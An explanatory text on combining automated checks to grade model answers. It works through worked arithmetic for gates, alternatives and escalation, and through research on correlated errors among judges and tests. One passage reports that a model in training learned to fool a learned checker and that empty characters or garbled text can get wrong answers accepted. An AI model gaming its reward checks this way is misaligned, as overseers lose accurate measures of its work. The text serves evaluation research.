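The library's answer contains a program, a fine and a statement about who has to pay it, so grading it takes several checks and a rule for combining their verdicts. The rule can matter as much as the checks. In the 1,000-answer example, with the same two checks, 95.5% of passed answers are right under one rule and 77.2% under another.

### Four arrangements

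With A and B standing for any two checks, the common arrangements are:

```
Routing:       if the answer is code, run the tests
               if it is a formal proof, run the kernel
               otherwise, compare it with the source

Gating:        pass if A passes and B passes

Alternatives:  pass if A passes or B passes

Escalation:    run A, the cheaper check
               if A is unsure, run B and use its verdict
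```

Real chains combine these. SWE-bench, for example, is a gate made of many tests, and the gate that certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 combined very different checks.

Tests and proofs are seldom combined in one gate because they seldom apply to the same claim. A test needs something to run and a proof checker needs a formal statement, but a sentence about junior cards has neither. Even for the library's program, the tests run the code, while the Lean proof is about a formula. To prove something about the code itself, somebody would have to write the code in Lean or define its programming language there. So most chains for mixed answers first route each part to a suitable check and then gate, passing the answer only if every part passes.

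### Two checks on the same answer

The arithmetic is simple if the checks' errors are independent, meaning that B is no more likely to accept a wrong answer or reject a right one because A has done the same.

In a gate, a wrong answer has to get past both checks, and a right answer is lost if either check rejects it:

$$\alpha_{\text{gate}} = \alpha_A\,\alpha_B \qquad \beta_{\text{gate}} = 1-(1-\beta_A)(1-\beta_B)$$

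With alternatives, a wrong answer needs to fool only one check, and a right answer is lost only if both reject it:

$$\alpha_{\text{alt}} = 1-(1-\alpha_A)(1-\alpha_B) \qquad \beta_{\text{alt}} = \beta_A\,\beta_B$$

Check A, from the 1,000-answer example, has a 20% false-pass rate and a 5% false-fail rate. A second check, B, has a 30% false-pass rate and a 10% false-fail rate. Of the 600 right answers, A passes 570, and B passes 513 of those. Of the 400 wrong answers, A passes 80, and B passes 24 of those.

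| Rule | Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Precision of a pass | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 570 | 80 | 87.7% | 30 |
| B alone | 540 | 120 | 81.8% | 60 |
| Both must pass | 513 | 24 | 95.5% | 87 |
| Either may pass | 597 | 176 | 77.2% | 3 |

Adding B to the gate removes 56 wrong answers and 57 right ones. That is worthwhile if using a wrong answer is worse than sending a right one to a person.

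A pass from A multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 4.75, and an independent pass from B multiplies them by another 3, so passing both multiplies them by 14.25. If only 100 of the 1,000 answers are right, the gate's precision is 61.3%, compared with 34.5% for A alone. But false fails add up as a gate gets longer. Ten independent checks that each reject 5% of right answers would together reject 40% of them.

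Real gates do worse than this arithmetic suggests. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested several gates on 500 answers to very hard exam questions. About 65 of the answers were right, and the judge models had no answer key. The pipelines in the table have three stages. A judge first guesses the question from the answer and compares its guess with the real question, then looks for factual and logical errors, and finally judges overall correctness.

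| Rule | Right answers passed | Precision of a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one simple question | 90.8% | 13.3% |
| o3, one judgement of correctness | 50.0% | 22.0% |
| o3, five such judgements, all must pass | 13.9% | 26.5% |
| o3 pipeline, one judgement per stage | 42.0% | 24.0% |
| o3 pipeline, three per stage, all must pass | 34.4% | 31.0% |
| o3 pipeline, five per stage, all must pass | 25.4% | 26.2% |
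| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro pipelines, both must pass | 24.6% | 40.0% |

Passing the simple question barely raised the chance that an answer was right, which was 13% to begin with. Requiring o3 and Gemini to agree tripled the precision, but only 16 right answers passed, along with 24 wrong ones. Using five judgements per stage instead of three made both figures worse.

Repeated judgements by one model aren't independent, because they tend to fail on the same answers. A single o3 judgement accepted about 26% of the wrong answers. If five such judgements were independent, all five would accept about 0.1% of the wrong answers, but all five accepted about 6%.

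Nie and colleagues then used an o3 pipeline to screen answers to 500 questions that nobody had answered on Stack Exchange. People reviewed 91 of the 144 questions with a passing answer and confirmed a right answer for only 10. Many of the wrong answers cited references that don't exist. A program that looks up references could catch that mistake, so adding a different type of check would probably help more than asking o3 again.

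### Checks on different parts of an answer

False-pass rates multiply only when both checks examine the same mistake. After routing, each check sees only its own part of the answer. Suppose A tests the library's program and B compares the explanation with the library's page:

| What is wrong with the answer | Chance that it passes the gate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% |
| Only the program | 0.20 × 0.90 = 18.0% |
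| Only the explanation | 0.95 × 0.30 = 28.5% |
| Both | 0.20 × 0.30 = 6.0% |

The 6% from the earlier calculation now applies only if both parts are wrong. If only the explanation is wrong, the tests can't detect the mistake, though they sometimes reject the answer for a bad reason. A chain of this type still has all the false fails of a long gate, but it catches any single mistake only about as often as the one check that covers it.

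### A second chance for rejected answers

Alternative checks are useful when the first check almost never passes a wrong answer but rejects many right ones, as scripts that compare a mathematical answer with an answer key do. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that more than 99% of the answers such scripts passed were right, but that the scripts rejected an average of 14% of right answers, often because of formatting.

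Huang and colleagues added a small language model that checks only the answers the script has rejected. The combination passed about three percentage points more of the right answers, and over 98% of its passes were still right. Only about a sixth of the answers the model checked were right, and about a third of those it passed were wrong. Overall precision still stayed high because the script had already passed most of the right answers.

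Using the combination as the reward in training gave an average score of 57.3 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0 for the script alone. Huang and colleagues then trained the small model to be a better checker. It recognised 62% of the right answers that the script had rejected, up from 49%, but the model in training learned to fool it, and the best score was only 55.6. They also found that empty characters or garbled text could make checkers of this type accept an answer. When an answer needs to pass only one of the checks, a model that finds such a trick for any of them can get wrong answers accepted, whereas a gate would still require it to get past the others.

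### Paying for a better check only when needed

Escalating from a cheap check to an expensive one saves money if the cheap check's confidence is low when it is likely to be wrong. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) has a weak judge model grade first and uses a stronger one only if the weak judge's confidence is below a threshold. It sets the threshold to guarantee a chosen level of agreement with people.

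Suppose the cheap check confidently passes a share $a$ of the wrong answers and is unsure about a share $u$. If the better check has a false-pass rate of $\alpha_B$, the rate for the chain is

$$\alpha = a + u\,\alpha_B$$

With $a$ at 10%, $u$ at 30% and $\alpha_B$ at 5%, this comes to 11.5%. A perfect second check would lower it only to 10%, because that 10% never reaches the second check.

*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) measured a related system, in which a small model answers first and an expensive model replaces any answer a judge rejects. On hard mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini as the judge accepted 42% of the wrong answers, and GPT-4.1 accepted only 5%. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers although only 39% were wrong, which implies it rejected about 15% of the right ones. Almost half of the questions then needed the expensive model, which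 eliminated much of the saving.

A better small model doesn't solve this, because its wrong answers can be harder to detect. On easier problems, GPT-4o mini accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from a model with 14 billion.

The system's own records can miss wrong answers that its checks accepted. Rajput and colleagues repeatedly retrained a small model on corrections to its rejected answers. The error rate of the answers delivered to users stayed near 3% by the judge's count but ranged from 14% to 32% when measured against the answer key, because the judge could not count the wrong answers it had accepted. This was a single training run, but the gap is too large to blame on chance. Finding such errors requires comparing a random sample of passed answers with a reference standard.

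### VERGE

Singh, Cassel and colleagues (2026), in *VERGE*, put routing, gating and fallbacks into one system. The system answers a question from a set of premises, checks its own answer and tries to repair it:

1. A language model writes an answer and splits it into claims that make sense by themselves.
2. The model sorts each claim into one of six types. Mathematical, logical and temporal claims go to Z3, a solver that works out whether a set of logical and numerical conditions can all be true at once. Commonsense, vague and probabilistic claims go to a panel of five judges, which vote with weights based on their stated confidence.
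3. For each claim that goes to Z3, the model writes three translations into formal logic. Z3 checks whether they are equivalent, and at least two must agree. If none do, the model tries to correct the translation or the claim goes to the judges.
4. Z3 compares the claim with the premises. The claim is entailed if it must be true, contradictory if it can't be true, and possible if the premises leave it open. If Z3 runs out of time or hits an error, the claim goes to the judges.
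5. A program turns the verdicts into a score and checks whether the claims are consistent with each other.
6. If the score is below 0.75 or the claims conflict, the model learns which claims to change and tries again, up to a total of three attempts.

One example is a scheduling puzzle from a law school admission test. Six students give reports over three days, one each morning and one each afternoon, and neither Olivia nor Robert can report in the afternoon. The model first gave the mornings to Robert, George and Helen, which forced Olivia into an afternoon. Z3 found the conflict, and on the second attempt the model correctly chose Olivia, Robert and Irving.

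Singh and colleagues tested the system on six benchmarks. They also removed the routing, by sending every claim to Z3, and removed Z3, by sending every claim to the judges. These are the percentages of right final answers with the model GPT-OSS-120B:

| Benchmark | One attempt | Full VERGE | Every claim to Z3 | Every claim to judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO (logic) | 32.0 | 84.7 | 81.6 | 80.8 |
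| ProofWriter (deduction) | 52.4 | 89.9 | 84.6 | 75.8 |
| ZebraLogic (puzzles) | 84.0 | 91.0 | 90.9 | 70.2 |
| AR-LSAT (law school test) | 87.8 | 91.7 | 87.4 | 84.6 |
| BBEH (mixed reasoning) | 38.4 | 58.9 | 50.2 | 41.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14.2 | 30.5 | 15.2 | 13.2 |

Routing made almost no difference on ZebraLogic, where nearly everything can be written in logic, but it doubled the score on Humanity's Last Exam, where much of the material can't be. A solver may reject a sensible everyday claim because nobody wrote down the background facts it depends on. On three benchmarks, using only the judges scored worse than a single attempt with no checking, so some repairs must have turned right answers into wrong ones. On FOLIO, however, the judges alone produced most of the improvement. That gain may come partly from a second model's knowledge, because the judge model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet,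 did much better on FOLIO by itself than GPT-OSS-120B did.

These figures measure final answers after several attempts. They don't give the false-pass or false-fail rate of VERGE's verdict, which depends heavily on its scoring formula. An entailed claim scores 1.0, one that the judges support 0.9, a possible one 0.7, and anything else 0. With $\bar{s}$ for the average and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation, the answer's score is

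$$S = \bar{s} \times \max\left(0.5,\; 1 - \frac{\sigma}{\bar{s} + 0.01}\right)$$

The second factor lowers the score when the verdicts vary. The formula gives these results:

| Verdicts on the claims | Score | High enough to pass? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 supported by judges | 0.90 | Yes |
| 4 entailed, 1 possible | 0.82 | Yes |
| 9 entailed, 1 contradictory | 0.60 | No |
| 22 entailed, 1 contradictory | 0.755 | Yes |

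An answer that Z3 never examined can therefore outscore one that is mostly proved. A long answer can also pass with a claim that contradicts the premises, because the consistency check in step 5 leaves out claims already marked as contradictory. (The worked example doesn't quite follow the formula, since claims marked "possible" score 0.70 in the first round and 0.95 in the second.) If no attempt passes, VERGE returns the one with the highest score, so users need to know whether the answer they receive passed.

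Singh and colleagues also tested the routing on 54 claims, some of them traps such as "the team gave 110% effort", which contains a number but isn't mathematics. The router sent 94% of the claims to the right place. It sent one of the 32 informal claims to Z3, which they call a safe failure because the claim can still go to the judges. Their figures imply that it also sent two of the 22 formal claims to the judges. This seems less safe, because those claims don't go back to Z3 and can still score 0.9.

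### Learning the checks and routing a checklist

VERGE's designers chose its checks by hand. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) has a language model write them, starting from answers already labeled right or wrong. The model proposes several small sets of Python functions, each function testing one property of an answer. By default, an answer passes only if every function accepts it. In a second prompt, the model sees examples of the best set's false passes and false fails and identifies what is wrong with the set. In a third, it writes improved versions. After 20 rounds, the search returns the best set, which contains one to six functions.

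The score that guides the search is F1, which is high only if most passed answers are right and most right answers pass. F1 rose from 55.6 to 96.4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro's checks on a benchmark of travel-booking tasks, and from 38.8 to 80.1 for GPT-5.4's checks on AIME problems. The reported scores appear to come from the same labelled answers that guided the search (only 60 for AIME), so scores on new answers would probably be lower. When Pezeshkpour and Hruschka applied the travel-booking checks to answers from a different model, F1 fell from 96.4 to 74.3 for Gemini's checks and from 85.1 to 49.7 for GPT-5.4's.

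One of the printed functions suggests why. It rejects a travel-booking answer if the final message contains a phrase such as "unable to find". This rule may have identified failed attempts in the labelled examples, but it would also reject an accurate report that no flight exists.

*Auto-Eval Judge* (Bhonsle, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) grades agents using the long logs they leave of their work. It routes the items on a checklist instead of the claims in an answer. A model turns the task into yes-or-no questions and searches the log for evidence about each. The system classifies each question by whether it needs outside facts, reasoning or code. Questions about facts or code go to a group of agents that can search the web and run programs, while reasoning questions go to a single model call. A model then reads all the results and gives one verdict.

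This agreed with human graders on 26 of 42 general tasks and 28 of 38 coding tasks. GPT-4o, which saw only the final output, agreed on 24 in each set. Gains of two and four tasks could easily be chance, and the system still passed 43% of the general tasks that the agent had failed. Some errors occurred because the search picked out a line of the agent's plan from the log, which the grader then treated as proof that the agent had carried out the plan.

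### Counting no verdict

A chain also needs a rule for checks that don't finish. Suppose B times out on a fifth of the answers it receives, whether they are right or wrong. A sends it 650 answers, so it times out on 130, of which 114 are right and 16 are wrong. The score for the same 1,000 answers then depends on what the program does with those 130:

| Treatment of no verdict | Answers passed | Score | Precision of a pass |
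|---|---|---|---|
| Count as a fail | 430 of 1,000 | 43.0% | 95.5% |
| Leave out of the total | 430 of 870 | 49.4% | 95.5% |
| Count as a pass | 560 of 1,000 | 56.0% | 93.7% |

All three scores are below the true 60%. Counting timeouts as passes comes closest only because it hides some of B's false fails, and it lets more wrong answers through. A clearer approach is to report 430 passes, 440 fails and 130 answers without a verdict, then send the 130 to another check or a person.

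Feng, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *VERICOT*, show how large the effect can be. Their system translates each step of a model's reasoning into logic and checks that it follows from the question, a document or common sense. It separates contradictory steps from unsupported ones and ones it couldn't translate. On a set of tax-law questions, 80.0% of the answers were right, but only 15.2% had reasoning that passed. Counting everything else as a fail would reject five out of six right answers, though some of those would deserve to fail if the grade concerns the reasoning. Of the tax-law answers that passed, 87.0% were right, compared with 80.0% of all answers. On biomedical questions the gain was smaller, from 81.4% to 84.3%, so a pass there is only weak evidence that the answer is right.

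Some chains use a fallback when a check gives no verdict. In *SciIF* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, a judge model takes over if a rule doesn't apply or can't parse the answer. An answer that a rule has rejected is not checked again, unlike in the alternatives arrangement that Huang and colleagues used. *EdgeJury* (2026) instead has a separate label for claims it can't settle. It compares each claim in an answer with several models' earlier answers, and marks the claim "contradicted" if any of them contradicts it, "consistent" if three support it and none contradicts it, and "uncertain" otherwise.

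The rule for handling a missing verdict can also be hidden in code. One of AutoPyVerifier's functions for programming problems returns "true" if no tests could run, so a missing result counts as a pass. A function for AIME problems returns "false" if the final answer or the reference answer is missing. A language model extracts the final answer beforehand, so a correct response fails if the model can't find the answer in it. In VERGE, a claim that leaves the judges uncertain scores 0, the same as a contradictory one.

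### Cost, routing mistakes and partial credit

In a plain gate, the order of the checks affects the cost but not which answers pass. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), which evaluates tools for checking citations, a model-based check costs cents and a rule-based one about a hundredth as much. If A costs 0.02 cents and B costs 2 cents, checking 1,000 answers costs $13.20 with A first and $20.13 with B first, because the second check runs only on answers that passed the first. A good general rule is to start with the check that costs least per answer it rejects.

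The order of checks matters more when they can time out. If the first check times out and the program stops there, an answer that the second check would have rejected gets no verdict. Running the remaining checks is better, because a single fail settles the result of a gate.

Routing mistakes are easy to miss because they look like mistakes by the model. In *General-Reasoner* (2025), a rule-based mathematics checker graded 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct, drawn from many subjects. It marked only 22.2% of them correct and did worst on lists and text. A score based on that checker would depend mostly on the format of the answers. An evaluator can detect this problem by counting failures for each type of answer and reading a few from any type with unusually many.

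Partial credit changes scores too. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) gives examples of a strict script rejecting a right answer because of its layout, and of o3, as a judge, giving credit for a partly correct set of solutions. If every answer listed three of a question's four solutions, a strict check would give a score of 0%, a check with partial credit 75%, and a lenient pass-or-fail judge 100%.

Choices like these can change which model ranks first. Nie and colleagues ranked five models with six validation methods, and four of the models came first under at least one method.

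A single overall verdict also hides which property failed. Bhonsle and colleagues give the example of an agent that had to name, without abbreviations, the city where some moth specimens ended up. It answered "St. Petersburg". The checklist marked the city as correct but failed the answer for abbreviating "Saint", so the overall verdict was "no", even though someone who wanted to know where the specimens are would call the answer right.

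### One answer through a whole chain

Suppose the library's model gives this program, which returns the fine in cents:

```python
def fine(days):
    return min(20 * max(days - 3, 0), 1000)
```

It adds two sentences: "A book 45 days late costs $8.40. Members under 16 pay no fines." A chain could grade the answer like this:

1. A model splits the answer into the program, the calculation and the claim about members under 16.
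2. The program goes to the test script, which tries 2, 4, 45 and 365 days. The results are 0, 20, 840 and 1,000 cents, so it passes.
3. The calculation goes to a separate script, which takes three days from 45, multiplies by 20 cents and applies the limit. It gets $8.40, so this part passes too. (A grounding judge might have rejected it, so the routing matters here.)
4. The claim about younger members goes to a grounding judge, which finds support in the page's two sentences about junior cards, so it passes.
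5. The gate sees three passes and accepts the answer.

But the answer is wrong. The program has no input for age or card type, so it charges a 12-year-old $8.40 for a book 45 days late, while the second sentence says the child pays nothing. All three checks gave correct results for the material they received, but the tests covered only the number of days late, and the judge had only the sentence.

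A check across the parts can find this, as VERGE's consistency check does for claims. One way is to turn each sentence into a test of the program. The first sentence becomes a test for 45 days, which passes. The second becomes a test for a 12-year-old, which can't run because the program doesn't accept an age. A chain that counts this as a pass would accept the answer again, and one that records only "no verdict" would leave the fault for a person to find. Since the library's page requires different treatment for junior cards, a missing input should count as a fail here. The final record might look like this:

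| Part | What the check tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Fines for four numbers of days | Pass |
| "$8.40" | The arithmetic under the adult rule | Pass |
| "Members under 16 pay no fines" | Support in the library's page | Pass |
| Program and first sentence | Same fine for 45 days | Pass |
| Program and second sentence | No fine for a 12-year-old | Fail: no input for age or card |

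## Checks that fail on the same answers

The library's last answer passed because each check tested a different part of it. A wrong answer can also pass when two checks test the same part and both miss the mistake in it. A shared error is a mistake that two checks, or a check and the model it grades, make on the same answer.

In the 1,000-answer example, check A passes 570 right answers and 80 wrong ones. If check B errs independently of A, it cuts these to 513 and 24, so 95.5% of the answers that pass both are right. If B instead accepts every wrong answer that A accepts, the two checks together pass 513 right answers and 80 wrong ones, and only 86.5% are right. That is worse than the 87.7% for A alone, because B removes 57 right answers and no wrong ones. B's false-pass rate can be 30% in both cases, because the 120 wrong answers it accepts, out of 400, can include all 80 that A accepts.

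Most real pairs of checks fall somewhere between these extremes:

| Share of A's false passes that B also accepts | Wrong answers that pass both | Precision of a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (independent) | 24 | 95.5% |
| 50% | 40 | 92.8% |
| 70% | 56 | 90.2% |
| 90% | 72 | 87.7% |
| 100% | 80 | 86.5% |

Adding a check to a gate raises precision only if the check passes a smaller share of the remaining wrong answers than of the remaining right ones. B passes 90% of the right answers, so it stops helping once it also passes 90% of the remaining wrong ones.

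### Measuring the overlap

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two graders that judge the same claims. With $\rho$ for the correlation between their errors on wrong answers, the false-pass rate of a gate is

$$\alpha_{\text{gate}} = \alpha_A\alpha_B + \rho\sqrt{\alpha_A(1-\alpha_A)\,\alpha_B(1-\alpha_B)}$$

When $\rho$ is zero, this is the product for independent checks. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average $\rho$ of about 0.25 for the written verdicts of pairs of language models. At that value, A and B would together accept 10.6% of wrong answers instead of 6%, or 42 answers instead of 24. The combined rate cannot exceed the lower of the two false-pass rates, which is 20% here.

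The direct way to measure the overlap is to run both checks on answers known to be wrong and count how many pass both. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, points out that these wrong answers should come from the model itself, since a check may easily catch invented mistakes but miss the ones the model tends to make.

Proving that some shared errors exist doesn't require labelled answers. Gorbett and colleagues write pairs of claims in which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two judges both accept both claims, they have both accepted a false one, even if nobody knows which it is. In their experiments, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and this test alone could establish that at least 11% were. The test misses every case where both judges accept the false claim and reject the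 true one, because their verdicts are then consistent.

### One model writes the answer and the tests

The most obvious source of shared error is a model that checks its own work. If the library's model leaves out the grace period, it may write a program that charges $9.00 for a book 45 days late and a test with $9.00 as the expected fee.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how often a model's tests catch faults in its own code. They had five models write programs for tasks from three benchmarks and kept the faulty programs that passed at least half of the reference tests. The model's new tests caught about 14% of the faults when it wrote them in a conversation that already contained its faulty program, and about 25% when it wrote them in a new conversation with only the task description.

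A model that sees the code seems to treat it as the specification. Once it had the code, adding the task description raised the detection rate by only 1.9 percentage points on average. Step-by-step reasoning, a round of self-checking and more tests all failed to close the gap. The two sets of tests ran about the same share of the code, so the difference is probably in their expected results, although Konstantinou and colleagues did not measure that directly.

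A test can miss a fault by not reaching it, as well as by requiring the wrong result. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found that when a model writes tests for a buggy program, most of the tests that the program passes also pass on the corrected version, so they don't reach the bug. Even tests written from the description alone missed about three quarters of the faults, partly because Konstantinou and colleagues had picked faults that were hard to find.

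Asking a model to reread its own answer has the same weakness. Han cites a study in which 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors but caught the same errors when someone else presented them. In *SIEVE*, Kim tested six small models on grade-school mathematics and found that none became more accurate by checking its own answers.

Mathematical checks written as code have this weakness too. In *Cross-Family Symbolic Verification for Contamination-Robust Selective Prediction on LLM Math Reasoning*, Alwani and Wang had one model write both a solution to each MATH-500 problem and the assertions (conditions that a program tests as it runs) to check it. They report an overall false acceptance rate of 13.8%, with the rate rising from 1.4% on the easiest of five difficulty levels to 30.8% on the hardest.

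The 13.8% figure is probably the share of passed answers that were wrong, rather than the share of wrong answers that passed. Its 95% confidence interval, 10.2% to 18.0%, fits a sample of about 300 answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model that wrote the solutions, got about 77% of the 500 problems right, so it made only about 117 mistakes, too few to make up that sample. If about 300 answers passed and 13.8% of them were wrong, roughly 42 of the 117 mistakes passed, a false-pass rate of about 36%.

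The share of passing answers that are wrong can also rise with difficulty when the check's error rates stay the same. With check A's rates, 2.3% of passing answers are wrong when 90% of all answers are right, and 32.9% are wrong when 30% of all answers are right.

### Using a different model family

Alwani and Wang then had a model from another family (a line of models from one developer, such as Qwen or Llama) write the check. This model reads the problem but not the solution, and writes a short program that tests a proposed answer with SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A filter that needs no answer key removes faulty programs, and an answer passes only if the programs from several models agree.

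The strictest version accepted 171 answers on 498 problems, and all 171 were right, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2%. But if the solver got about 77% of the problems right, more than half of its right answers failed or got no verdict. On competition problems published after the solver's training, the method accepted only 3% to 12% of answers, though these were still right. The newer problems are the fairer test, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B can reproduce 54.6% of MATH-500 word for word.

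It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from changing the model family, because the new check also hides the solution from the checker, filters the programs and requires agreement. Konstantinou and colleagues' result suggests that hiding the solution would have helped even with the same model.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compared 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that checking by a model from another family worked better than checking by the same model or its relatives. The benefit shrank as the two models became more similar. The checker also has to be good enough. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, a stronger model from another family improved the choice among a model's candidate answers by 3.5 points, while a weaker one made the choice 2.3 points worse than when the model chose for itself.

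### Different models, same wrong answers

Developers train their models on much of the same text, so a popular misconception can end up in all of them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong:

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong option | Expected if wrong options were chosen at random |
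|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Random choice is a low baseline for agreement on wrong answers. Question writers make some wrong options tempting, so people would also agree more often than chance. But tempting options can't easily explain the agreement between every pair of models. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has disclosed a connection between them.

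Models agreed more often on wrong answers when they came from the same company or shared an underlying architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when their makers and designs differed. Shared errors matter when a judge model grades by comparing an answer with its own, because it passes a wrong answer that matches its own and fails a right one if its own is wrong. Kim and colleagues found that such judges overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones.

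Agreement can be higher still in a specialised field. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. (The vote also counted weak models equally with strong ones, so shared errors may not account for the whole shortfall.)

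Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses the overlap as a number of independent votes. If $k$ judges have errors with an average correlation of $\bar{\phi}$, they are worth about

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

independent judges. Nine judges from seven families labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether one follows from the other. Their average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine gave the same label, it was right 90.9% of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

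The reference label in that experiment was the most common one among 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. Ambiguous labels are probably not the whole explanation, though, because the count was also about two on a different task, choosing the better of two responses.

Gorbett and colleagues tested whether pairing graders from different model families reduces shared errors, using probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. For one type of probe, pairing different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. For another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, mostly because some graders were much more accurate than others. These results may not carry over to written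 verdicts. They also concern claims that neither model wrote, so they don't contradict the finding that a model shouldn't check its own work. They suggest that accuracy should come before model family when choosing a second judge.

### Programs written from the same specification

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the output that most versions agree on. The gain in reliability depends on the versions failing on different inputs.

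*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether radar signals justify launching an interceptor missile. They worked from one specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, and then all 27 ran on a million more. Twenty-three versions gave the right result on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. But two or more versions failed on the same test much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some tests eight versions failed.

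Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two researchers accused them of misdescribing it. Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students, using the same specification, five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Forty-eight programs passed the 200-test screen. On a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Shared failures occurred across different agents and languages, and many came from parts of the specification that were ambiguous or especially hard.

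Using a different programmer, model or language doesn't help much when the wording is easy to misread. If the library's page said "20 cents a day after three days", one reader might charge 20 cents for a book four days late and another might charge 80. If the library meant 20, a model that writes the program, a second that writes the tests and a third that judges the explanation could still all choose 80, and only someone who knows what the library meant could catch the mistake.

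Voting still helped despite the shared errors. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and took the majority's output. Failures per million tests fell from an average of 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three, and about two thirds of the groups never failed. If the failures had been independent, the average group would have failed less than once per million tests.

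A faulty reference solution can also cause the same error in several checks. Suppose somebody works out the expected fines with a spreadsheet that ignores the grace period. The test script, the answer key and the worked examples for a judge model may all come from that spreadsheet, so passing all three checks would be no better evidence than passing one. Knight and Leveson recognised this risk in their experiment, which judged every version against a separate reference program. If all 28 programs, including the reference, had the same fault, no test would reveal it. They thought this very unlikely because the reference program had already been through several million tests. A proof kernel translated from another can inherit its faults in a similar way.

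### More checks of the same kind

Han explains that asking the same judge repeatedly soon stops helping. Some wrong answers pass a check nearly every time, and others hardly ever do. The first few checks remove the ones that are easy to catch, so the wrong answers left for later checks are mostly the ones most likely to pass.

With $r$ for the share of answers that are right, and $m_k$ for the share of wrong answers that get past all $k$ checks, the precision of a pass is $r/(r+(1-r)m_k)$ if no check ever rejects a right answer. Han works this out for an invented case in which half of the answers are right, each check accepts 30% of wrong answers on average, and the correlation between verdicts is 0.3:

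| Number of checks | Wrong passes if independent | Wrong passes if correlated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

The first row is the same in both columns, so a trial with a single check gives no warning of the difference.

If some wrong answers pass every time, precision has an upper limit. Suppose 20 of the 400 wrong answers in the 1,000-answer example pass every judge of a certain kind. Then adding more of those judges can't raise precision above 600 out of 620, or 96.8%.

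False fails make this worse, because a judge may keep rejecting right answers that have an unusual style, and each extra round removes more of them. Han shows that adding checks eventually lowers precision if right answers that almost always pass are rarer than wrong answers that do, even when each check is useful alone. This may explain why precision fell in Nie and colleagues' experiment when o3 went from three judgements per stage to five, although so few answers passed that the drop could be chance. Han advises changing the model family, the type of check or the source of evidence instead of adding more of the same checks.

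### Drawing candidates until one passes

When a system keeps drawing until an answer passes, each draw is another chance for a wrong answer to pass. On a hard question where 2% of draws are right, only about 9% of the answers that pass check A are right. Drawing more doesn't change that figure, but it makes a pass more likely. With 20 draws the chance of a pass is 99%, so the system would log success on nearly every such question, even though most of the accepted answers would be wrong.

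Adding check B raises the 9% to 22.5% if the two checks err independently, but lowers it to 8.0% if B accepts every wrong answer that A accepts.

When questions vary in difficulty, redrawing lowers the share of accepted answers that are right. Suppose half of the questions are easy, with 90% of draws right, and half are hard, with 2% right. With one draw per question, 80% of the answers that pass A are right, because most hard questions produce no pass. If the system redraws until every question has a pass, half of the accepted answers are to hard questions, and only 53% of all accepted answers are right.

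Stroebl and colleagues found this effect with real programs. They drew at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval+, a set of short Python problems. A program passed if it met the original, limited tests, and counted as right if it met a much larger set. Questions that needed more draws tended to be harder and to produce more false passes. As a result, some weak models' passing programs were right less often than unchecked programs from GPT-4o, so those models could not match a single GPT-4o draw with any number of attempts.

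Most of this gap came from tasks with poor tests, so better tests would narrow it. Stroebl and colleagues did not settle whether tests written by a language model would be better or worse than tests written by people. Later results from Konstantinou and colleagues are a reason for caution about such model-written tests, at least when the model has seen the code being tested.

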